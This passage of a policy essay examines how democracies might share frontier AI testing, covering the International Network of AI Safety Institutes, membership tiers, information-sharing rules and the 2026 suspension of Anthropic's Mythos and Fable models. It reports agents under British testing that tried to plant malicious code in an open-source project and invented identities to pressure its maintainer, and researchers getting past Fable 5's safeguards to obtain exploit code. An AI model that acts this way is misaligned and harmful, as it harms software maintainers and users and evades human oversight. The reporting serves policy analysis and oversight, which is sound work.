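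Singapore is hard to place in a core of democracies. It has a safety institute and skilled engineers, but one party has governed it since 1959, and Freedom House rates it only "partly free". The United Arab Emirates, a strong candidate for data centres, is further from democracy. Zelikow and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI was already considering cooperation with it, and warned that only a few governments might be able to protect data centres that do sensitive work. That warning concerns security, which a monarchy can take more seriously than an elected government does.

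Under Amodei's plan, such countries could join later by meeting the coalition's standards. They have a reason to change only if membership brings something they can't get otherwise. A monarchy that can already buy American chips, for example, has little to gain by rewriting its surveillance laws.

Amodei also sets conditions on how members behave, which are more precise than the word "democracy". Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he recommends for the United States. These would place autonomous weapons under the oversight of courts, legislatures and senior officers, and ban the domestic use of such weapons. They would also stop governments from buying people's data from companies for mass analysis, and give anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, access to AI as capable as the government's.

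Other members could check much of this by reading a country's laws, although secret surveillance would be harder to find. But the United States would not qualify today. By Amodei's account, current American law lets the government buy and analyse personal data in bulk, and his proposed ban on autonomous weapons at home has not been enacted. The coalition would have to admit its most important member on a promise to reform, and would then find it hard to refuse others the same terms.

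A member can also become less democratic after it joins. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay in which Amodei urges democracies not to use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The outlet worries that Amodei's own products could strengthen autocracy inside the United States. It notes that Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, and that American immigration authorities use Palantir to track down migrants.

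NATO's history suggests that allies rarely expel a useful member for its politics. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece stayed in after army officers seized power in 1967. NATO's treaty has no procedure for expulsion. The United States kept custody of the nuclear warheads in Greece, so the officers never controlled them during their seven years in power. Hosted models would give an AI coalition similar protection if a member's government turned repressive. This protection would work against any member except the United States, which hosts the developers. If American politics changed for the worse, the other members could leave, but they would have no frontier models of their own.

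### The American government since 2024

Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Zelikow and colleagues wrote that they expected the new administration at least to reaffirm the government's task of assessing dangerous AI. They were broadly right. In June 2026 Amodei welcomed an executive order from Trump as a move towards a greater government role.

They also advised against relying too much on "nationalization or blunt coercion" with companies. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), government action that same month took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Users in allied countries lost access too, although their governments had no part in the decision. Zelikow and colleagues had wanted officials to prepare a "playbook of options" for when AI began to speed up its own development, which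 they thought could happen as early as 2025. Rasser's title suggests that a year after that date, Washington still lacked options between inaction and a shutdown.

The institutions at the centre of the proposed core have proved less stable than the essay assumed. A national security memorandum of October 2024 made the American institute a hub for classified testing, but Zelikow and colleagues noted that the next president could rescind the memorandum. The next administration renamed the institute in 2025 and changed its priorities. A dispute in September 2026 over early access to American models strained the partnership with Britain, which was the intended base for expansion.

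The assumption that companies would hold the technology still stands. Governments still depend on the companies' cooperation, and the heads of the AI companies have signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord calls for industry-wide steps similar to his own plan for outside evaluators, and he wants Congress to make such steps compulsory. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Parekh reports that their senators are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but any bill will need the president's signature. An ally deciding in early 2027 whether to join an American-led core would not know what American law would require of the companies inside it.

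## The network of AI safety institutes and how it could grow

Governments that want to test AI models together already have a modest group for it. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. At the same summit, Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, launched a network of AI safety institutes. Its members met in San Francisco that November and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

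### Ten founders and no written test

The founders differed slightly from the governments that had signed in Seoul. Kenya had not signed, but Raimondo and Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, confirmed it as the last founding member in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Germany and Italy had signed but could take part only through the EU's seat, while France had a seat of its own.

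Countries evidently did not need an institute to join the Network. When it began, Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would create one, and France had only a testing programme at two research bodies. The founders had no written criteria, so any account of their reasons is partly guesswork. Kenya was the only African member and the only developing country. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) promised to engage partners "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development", which would have lacked credibility without a member like Kenya. France was about to host the next AI summit, which may be why it got its own seat when Germany and Italy did not.

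No other government had joined by July 2026, when the members met in Seoul again. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members. Not all have been equally active. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) names every member except Kenya at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a response to the pace of AI development. Politics probably mattered too. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes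 rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* notes, and the Trump administration had renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would have been odd for Washington to stay in a network with "Safety" in its name after dropping the word at home. The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), the standards agency it belongs to, wrote afterwards that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network.

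### What the institutes have to work with

The members' institutes differ widely in funding and staff. In late 2024 most had budgets of around $10 million a year, according to CSIS, and the more established ones had 20 to 30 staff. Britain was already spending about $65 million on its institute, which has since grown to more than 100 technical staff. The technology department, DSIT, plans to give it £60 million a year until 2029/30. The American institute's share of its agency's 2026 budget is $10 million, according to *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026). Germany is in the table below because it wants to join.

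| Institute | Money or staff | Power over developers | Access to frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66 million in 2025/26 | None | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| United States | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | None | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| EU AI Office | About 50 safety staff expected in late 2024 | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Can require it under the Act |
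| Germany (not a member) | €60–75 million a year proposed | None | None to Claude Mythos at first |

The EU's AI Office is the only regulator in the Network. The other institutes do research, run tests and write guidance, and they depend on developers' goodwill for access to anything that isn't public.

The American institute's new mission in 2025 put more weight on national security, innovation and competitiveness, as Wählisch describes. Its access to models has since improved. In May 2026 it announced it would test Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI models before release (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

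It is less certain what the American institute may tell anyone else. In June 2026 Budd (2026), an American senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the institute had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. An institute under such an order might still brief allies in private, but it would be an awkward partner for a network that mostly works in public. The institute also has no statute of its own to protect it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in July that giving it one would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. One NIST page gives the institute a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though most people kept using the second.

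### Three joint tests

The members' most concrete joint work has been running the same tests on the same models. They began with a pilot in late 2024, in which American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it had been given. The pilot was mainly meant to show whether separate teams could run a test the same way and get comparable results.

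Singapore led a larger second exercise on languages. Testers from nine members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Korean. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some kinds of harm, than in others. Both people and another AI model graded the answers, and the automated grades were more reliable in some cases than in others. The exercise is the best argument for having Kenya in the Network, since a small team of Kiswahili speakers can find weaknesses that a much richer institute would miss.

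The Network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. Australia, which had no large institute, took part by sending contributors from four organisations, including a national research agency and a private security firm. The testers focused on how to run such tests, because the methods were still too new for the scores to mean much.

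In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document on best practice, written mainly for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a benchmark, how to make two evaluations comparable, how to get a model to perform at its best and which records to keep.

This work is useful, but almost none of it required the members to trust one another. The first two exercises used open-weight models, and the third ran public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models, so a careless member probably could not have leaked much. Although the exercises are good evidence that testers from ten governments can work together, they are weak evidence that those governments could keep shared information secret.

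### Core, associate and observer states

Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed dividing the Network into tiers.

| Tier | Which states qualify | Votes and access | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Those with an established institute or equivalent body | Full vote; all shared resources | Contribute to all activities, lead working groups, help run the Network |
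| Associate | Those whose work on AI safety is just beginning | No vote, but can watch decisions being made; some resources | Contribute to working groups and share relevant information |
| Observer | Other states | No part in decisions; selected resources for particular projects | Give expert advice |

Core states would also need strong cybersecurity, because they could see everything that members share. Associate status would also suit a state that does serious safety work but that core members are reluctant to trust, either for political reasons or because its systems are insecure. The observer tier would be open to companies and universities too.

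Adan and colleagues propose a small secretariat for the Network. Britain and the United States would probably hold permanent places, while one to three other core members would rotate. Permanent and single-project groups would do much of the work. A project group is a good place to try out a newcomer because any trouble ends with the project. The AUKUS founders took the same project-based approach with Japan.

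If these criteria had applied in November 2024, Kenya and Australia would have joined as associates. That might have been fair, since neither could contribute much at the time, but it would have given Kenya, the Network's only African member, second-class status from the start. Both countries now have institutes, according to Wählisch's list, and could ask for promotion.

CSIS, an American think tank, suggested instead that members who contribute more money, time and expertise should have more say. It expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge, and wanted the United States to earn the leading role. The result would now depend on what counts as a contribution, because Britain is well ahead on funding but the United States has more of the AI companies.

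The EU would also pose a difficulty once members started voting. The EU and France already hold two of the ten seats. If Germany and Italy became core members, the EU and its member states would have four of the twelve votes.

### What members can safely tell each other

Tiers determine who may see shared material, but someone still has to decide what to share. The members' founding promise was only to exchange research and test results "as appropriate". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) tries to specify what that means for the two institutes that know the most.

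Under the framework, an institute takes information that would be useful to share and checks whether it is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or otherwise threaten national security. If neither is true, the institute should share it by default. If the answers are unclear, it should decide case by case. If the risk is plain, it should keep the information from the Network for now, though it might still share it separately with a trusted ally.

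Thurnherr calls information that is safe to share "No Brainers". One example is a definition of what counts as an AI incident, which would help if governments later wanted a common system for reporting incidents. Detailed testing methods fall in the "Gray Area". Other institutes need them to run good tests, but they can include techniques that an attacker could also use to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. Thurnherr puts the results of testing a model before its release under "High Trust", along with the model's weights.

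Under this scheme, if the British institute finds in March that an unreleased model is good at attacking banks, the finding is high-trust material. If the company releases the model in May, the finding moves into the grey area, and Britain could consider passing at least a summary to the other members. But they would then learn about the danger only once customers, and possibly attackers, already had the model. That is too late to be much help to a country whose banks need weeks to repair their software.

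Thurnherr expects the categories to need frequent revision. The British and American institutes have to be careful with the information companies give them, partly because companies share it voluntarily and could stop. If the law compelled companies to cooperate, this reason for secrecy would weaken, but leaks would still be a danger.

The members seem to have reached a similar view in practice. In 2026 the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons and ways around a model's safeguards.

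Together, the two proposals imply a smaller inner group than either describes. Core states would have access to everything the Network shares, but Adan and colleagues also think some pre-release information is too sensitive for some core members. Governments would continue to share that information in pairs, mostly between Britain and the United States.

### Three candidates

If the network adds a state with a strong institute, Germany is the obvious candidate, although its institute is not yet strong in practice. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the German government announced the institute's launch in Berlin on 31 August 2026. For now it is a virtual body that draws on staff from two existing agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for network regulation. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that Germany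 wants the institute to join the international network.

Germany would gain most from material in the grey area. Pralle and colleagues point out that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend on what partners abroad are willing to share. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* reports that the country had no access to Claude Mythos at first. In return, Germany would bring engineers, an experienced cybersecurity agency and possibly the second-largest budget in the Network.

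The main risk is that developers stop trusting the institute. The network regulator also helps enforce the EU's AI Act in Germany. A company that voluntarily shared information with the institute might worry that the regulator would use it to ask the European Commission to act against the company. The government has said the institute will not regulate, but the two agencies behind it do. Pralle and colleagues suggest giving those agencies only general findings that do not identify a developer.

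In Germany, federally funded bodies generally may not pay staff more than the government pays its own, which makes it hard to hire people AI companies also want. *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, recommends an exemption from this rule and a legal basis that would eventually let the institute see classified material.

Germany could sensibly start with associate status and a part in the next joint test. Core membership could follow once its institute has a permanent legal form, its own staff and a clear separation from the regulators. Germany would lose little by waiting. The British and German governments have already agreed to share best practice on testing, align their research and exchange expertise (German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*). France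 and Germany announced a similar partnership in July (MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026)).

A country might have two or three capable AI developers but weak security, with its government's testers working on ordinary office computers. Joining the network would give it free testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect, and advice on how to use it. In return, it could give members access to models that they may not otherwise be able to examine before release, which is more valuable than money. If the network excluded the country, its developers would also be outside any common testing practice.

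The danger is that methods could leak, even without spying. Thurnherr notes that work that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable too. Testers with close ties to local developers could therefore pass on a method in good faith and help those developers build a more capable model.

Here the order of the steps matters more than it does for Germany:

1. The state joins as an associate and receives only material that would do no harm in public.
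2. Its testers join one project and use a model that stays on another member's computers, so that they have no weights to lose.
3. Outside inspectors check its systems against a standard that the core members wrote before it applied.
4. If it passes, it receives grey-area material for that project and no other.
5. It gets a vote after it has handled such material without trouble for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

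The state might refuse the inspection as an insult, particularly if the core members had never passed one. They could deal with this by going through the same inspection first. They would also have to grant the promised vote. If the state opened its developers' models to foreign testers and still had no vote years later, it would have good reason to leave.

Adan and colleagues note that it could be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join the Network, and mention regional institutes as an alternative. Five neighbouring states could each pay $2 million a year for a shared institute with a budget of $10 million, which was typical in 2024, and a team of 20 or 30 people. If they split the same money among five separate institutes, each would have about five people, too few to do much original testing.

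The states would gain a seat that none of them could afford alone. The Network would gain more languages, incident reports from places it knows little about, and a better claim to represent more than rich countries. It could also bring in five governments without adding five delegations to every meeting.

The EU shows that this can work, but its AI Office has shared laws and a permanent civil service behind it, which most regions lack. The five states would have to agree on who appoints the director, whose secrecy laws apply to the staff and how to cast their shared vote when they disagree. If all five governments could read everything the institute received, adding this one member would give the Network five more places where a leak could happen. A better arrangement would let only the institute's staff see grey-area material, and they would send the governments a summary.

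If Kenya's neighbours set up an East African institute, Kenya, which is already a member of the network, could give up its own seat and be represented by the institute, or keep its seat as well, as France does alongside the EU. The institute should start as an associate, with a budget its countries have committed for several years, because a shared institute can collapse if its largest contributor leaves. It could become a full member once it has led a project, most naturally one on the region's languages.

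### Obstacles to a larger Network

Developers have good reasons to dislike a network whose members share test results. They give models to the British and American institutes voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues think a key reason is that the companies operate in those countries and feel pressure from their governments. The Network can't apply that pressure. A company that expected ten governments to see its results, including a regulator with the power to fine it, might stop cooperating. Adan and colleagues therefore advised against sharing pre-release access across the Network.

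That argument is persuasive for unreleased models, but it is weak against sharing methods, software or results on open-weight models, which is most of what the Network does. Wählisch warns that, under the present arrangement, an institute may hesitate to criticise a company whose next model it wants to test, and that companies can mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found. If several institutes knew the findings, a company would find it harder to give a flattering account of them.

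Weak security among members is a more serious objection, and it applies to existing members as well as newcomers. In July 2026 AI agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute found the problem itself, published an account and set out to change its testing practices.

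This was the best-funded institute in the Network and had years of experience, so a rule that admitted states based on budget or staff skill would easily have let it through. An admission test therefore has to check what an agent can reach during an institute's experiments, who is watching it and who can shut it down. Members would need to repeat the check because practices that are good enough for current models may not be for later ones.

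The lack of admission rules has caused no public crisis so far, mainly because the Network has not tried to grow. It had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible when Adan and colleagues described it in 2024, and CSIS found that members decided by consensus or individual opt-in only because they had not chosen another method. India has an institute but is not a member. If it applied, supporters could rightly say that it meets the same standard as current members, but opponents could rightly object that no such standard exists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had five written factors to consider when India applied to join it, and still could not settle the matter.

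A short rule agreed in advance would avoid much of this. Members could publish the security standard, let any state with an institute apply as an associate, and require two-thirds of core members to approve an associate's promotion to the core. With ten core members, promotion would take seven votes, so no single government could block a candidate. The United States might not accept such a rule, but it could still refuse to share its own findings with a member it distrusted, which protects it better than a veto over membership.

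Governments have so far preferred to avoid the problem by making bilateral agreements. On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed to share information about frontier AI capabilities and exchange staff (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Both were founding members of the Network, and they evidently wanted closer cooperation than it offered. A month earlier the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had said that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute after it tested Mythos (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Bilateral agreements are quick to make, and each side chooses a partner it trusts. But they leave out countries that have little to offer in exchange, and these often have the weakest defences.

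### Measurement and secret work

The Network as a whole could not do the secret defensive research that Zelikow and colleagues want from a small inner circle. Its members are very different kinds of bodies. Singapore's institute began inside a university and South Korea's inside a research organisation, while the EU's is a regulator. Germany's has no legal route to classified documents yet. Even the American institute leads only unclassified evaluations, according to the NIST page on its mission. According to Budd's letter, an executive order of June 2026 gave tasks to the Treasury and the National Security Agency, so some of the most sensitive American work may end up in agencies that have never belonged to the Network.

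A few members could do such work separately. The British institute seems most suitable, since its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and other staff have national security backgrounds. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Within the Network, this group would include at least Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. It would exclude Japan, France and Singapore unless they made separate arrangements, although Singapore has done more than most members to run the joint tests.

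Keeping the secret work separate would also protect the Network. Its guidance is useful because evaluators anywhere can read it and check the reasoning. If members suspected that others were saving important findings for a classified version, they would have less reason to contribute their own. Britain and the United States already withhold some of what they know, so the suspicion would not be new, but a formal secret branch inside the Network would make it much worse.

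The joint tests can still help a smaller group choose its members. They let governments see whose testers are careful, who finishes the work and who reports embarrassing results, before anyone has to share secrets. Singapore could cite its record in the tests if it asked to join. It would still have to show that it can protect classified material, which exercises with public benchmarks can't test.

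## Who could use Claude Mythos in 2026

The Network's testers had practised mostly on models that anyone could download. In 2026 allied governments wanted access to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, an early version called Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Such a model can help defenders find and repair flaws, but it can also help attackers use them to break in.

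### Anthropic chooses its partners

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group it called Project Glasswing. The group's eleven launch partners were all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. They used the model through Anthropic or a cloud company, so none needed the weights. The early users included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

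Britain was the first ally to benefit. Its AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British banks would get access next.

In late April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos, citing security and a shortage of computing power. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, the company announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries.

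Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains how the company chose the organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and each maintained software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours a global payments network over the hospitals of a small ally such as New Zealand, which has about five million people.

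The new partners included Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. Others were in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, India and Japan. Anthropic chose them using its own admission test, without a treaty or vote, and the result was something close to a list of allies.

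### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

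The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, and that testers at the American institute considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders had little to check its account against because the Commerce Department did not publish the letter or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* pointed out at the time.

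Access returned in stages. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that a second letter on 26 June let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide the next day. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5.

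### How a customer list became foreign policy

Commerce often uses letters like Lutnick's to tell an American firm that it needs a licence for particular sales, such as chipmaking equipment for a named Chinese customer, but this letter applied to every foreigner. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

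The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three earlier opinions, the first from 2009, it had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

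Before the letter, Anthropic could ask whether a foreign applicant was secure and whether its software was important. Afterwards, the applicant also needed permission from the Commerce Department. The order applied equally to a Russian spy and a tester at Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the institute had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

The second letter set a different but equally odd rule, exempting approved organisations and their foreign employees. A French engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, while the EU's own cybersecurity agency could not. According to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, the first letter had not mentioned Mythos Preview. Some early users therefore kept the older model throughout, including two American firms, Cisco and Dragos, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s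 Mythos still have access after US order*.

Washington still had influence after the order ended. When the controls were lifted, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. It had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks, so it had good reason to ask before granting access, whether or not the law required it.

### What allies lost and what they said

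| User | Before 12 June | 12 to 30 June | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview; a few also had Mythos 5 | Lost Mythos 5; more than 100 organisations could use it from 26 June | Approved partners had Mythos 5.1 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release | Covered by the ban on foreign nationals | Reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 before release; tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
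| ENISA | Had an offer, but no agreed terms | Lost the offer | Testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, without Mythos 5.1 |
| Public users abroad | Fable 5 for three days | No access to Fable 5 | Fable 5, restored on 1 July |

Britain had the best access of any ally, but mainly for testing. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see both models before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That early access did not help the British hospitals, financial firms and researchers that had started using Fable 5 and lost it without warning.

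The British government asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the Lords, the minister said only that Britain was in touch with the American government, and declined to discuss its export decisions.

Britain's testing access also faltered in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute. Comparable American organisations did have it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, and the White House's short-lived request for first review of American models made those fears more reasonable. In public, the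 British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

The order probably deprived ENISA of promised access to the model rather than a working tool, a smaller loss than some headlines suggested. In early June ENISA was still negotiating how to use the model securely, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The European Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5, ten weeks after the controls ended, so the order cannot explain the whole delay. By then ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model, as Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

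The order came three days before a G7 summit in Évian, France. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when essential services depend on one provider. Andrea Renda, a policy researcher in Brussels, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Japan's government seems not to have commented publicly, although Japanese organisations were included in the June expansion.

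The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, and Emmanuel Macron, the host, expected progress, according to a report carried by Euronext. One diplomatic source told The Nightly that partners could be countries or companies (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). In response to questions, a White House official said the president's team had an open line of communication with allies.

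Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. That is probably right, since Americans lost the models too, but it is not very reassuring. Anthropic was already in a legal battle with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, and some observers suspected that the government had singled it out. An ally could lose a tool its banks relied on because of a dispute it had no part in.

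### GPT-5.6 and early access for one government

OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June, it released them first to a small group of "trusted partners" and told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks.

An informal request is harder for an ally to deal with than an order. A customer can challenge an export order in court, as one did in June, but has little to challenge when a company agrees to a request. The arrangement also let Washington see OpenAI's customer list before most allied governments could use the models.

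An executive order of 2 June had already asked developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of government testing before release. The administration had reportedly considered 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Early testing could help allies, because if officials find a weak safeguard before release, they have less reason to withdraw the model after foreign hospitals have started using it.

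But when Anthropic restored Fable 5, its promises of earlier access, staff and computing power for testers were all to the American government. If allied testers have to wait until the American review ends, and it takes the full 30 days, they get the model no earlier than the public. An allied institute would need to test during the same 30 days for its findings to affect the release.

### Reasons to withhold

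Few people involved wanted everyone to have Mythos. Anthropic wrote in early June that it did not have good enough safeguards for the general release of a model at that level, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The argument was about which users to trust and who should decide.

Theft is a smaller danger when users have access to a hosted model than when they hold its weights, but they still build up lists of software flaws that attackers could use until someone repairs them. The first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, so adding partners can make the list of unrepaired flaws grow. A spy could steal such a list from a foreign agency with weak security without the agency noticing.

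An authorised user could also misuse the model. Mythos can write working attacks, which many allied governments' intelligence services would want. US intelligence services would want them too, and Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos against adversaries. US officials might also worry that allied defenders would repair flaws the NSA was using, although no official is known to have given that as a reason.

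The government had little time for vetting, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. If officials believed that its safeguards had failed, a short suspension while they investigated was defensible. A ban based on nationality is harder to defend, because American criminals can exploit a failed safeguard just as foreign criminals can. The ban affected Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

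### Reasons to share

Allies run much of the same software as the United States. At Évian, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that Europeans and Americans use each other's technology and that their financial systems are connected, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). An attacker who gets into a European bank may be able to reach an American one.

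Allies need access to Mythos mainly for systems they built themselves, which American partners have little reason to check. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, European users get the fix too, even if no European has access to Mythos. But Microsoft will not examine the software that runs a Belgian hospital or a Spanish water company.

Delay also has a downside, because secrecy may contain these capabilities only briefly. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders with access could use those months to repair their systems, but ENISA spent three of them waiting for access. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that month that the ban hampered repairs and that the models were only an incremental advance on rivals, including a free Chinese one.

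Withdrawing access may also push allies towards other models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls these tools a game-changer for defenders, but only if access is reliable. A bank that may lose its best scanner overnight has to keep a second one, and may build its defences around whichever it is sure of keeping. That could be a Chinese open-weight model, which Washington can neither monitor nor switch off. In the Lords debate, one peer warned that the American restrictions "will happen again" and called for a British model. Several middle powers were planning their own models for similar reasons.

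The power to revoke access makes it safer for the United States to share a model with less trusted partners, but each revocation gives even trusted partners a reason not to depend on the model. The argument for sharing Mythos with allied testers and defenders is stronger than the argument for withholding it, provided that they meet the same security requirements as American partners. The June order did not test that argument, because Commerce never publicly claimed that any allied user had been careless.

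### What a standing rule would need

An ally would want to know in advance who can get access to which models and what could end that access. The events of 2026 suggest several terms.

Access should go to organisations, with conditions on how they check their staff. A rule based on individual nationality is difficult to enforce on a service with millions of users, and it excludes foreign experts at the companies doing defensive work. Testing, defence and ordinary use also need separate terms of access. A safety institute needs an unreleased model for a few weeks, a power company needs a released one for years, and most other users need only a version with safeguards.

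The rule would have to cover new versions, because Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5. An approved partner could receive each new version automatically unless someone objected within a set period, perhaps two weeks.

Suspension is the hardest part. No American government is likely to give up the power to act in an emergency, but it could agree to limits on how it uses that power:

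- If one organisation misuses the model, only that organisation loses access.
- If a safeguard fails, partners fall back to an older model while the company repairs it. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, so this was possible.
- The government gives allied governments its reasons, in secret if necessary, and reviews the suspension by a fixed date.
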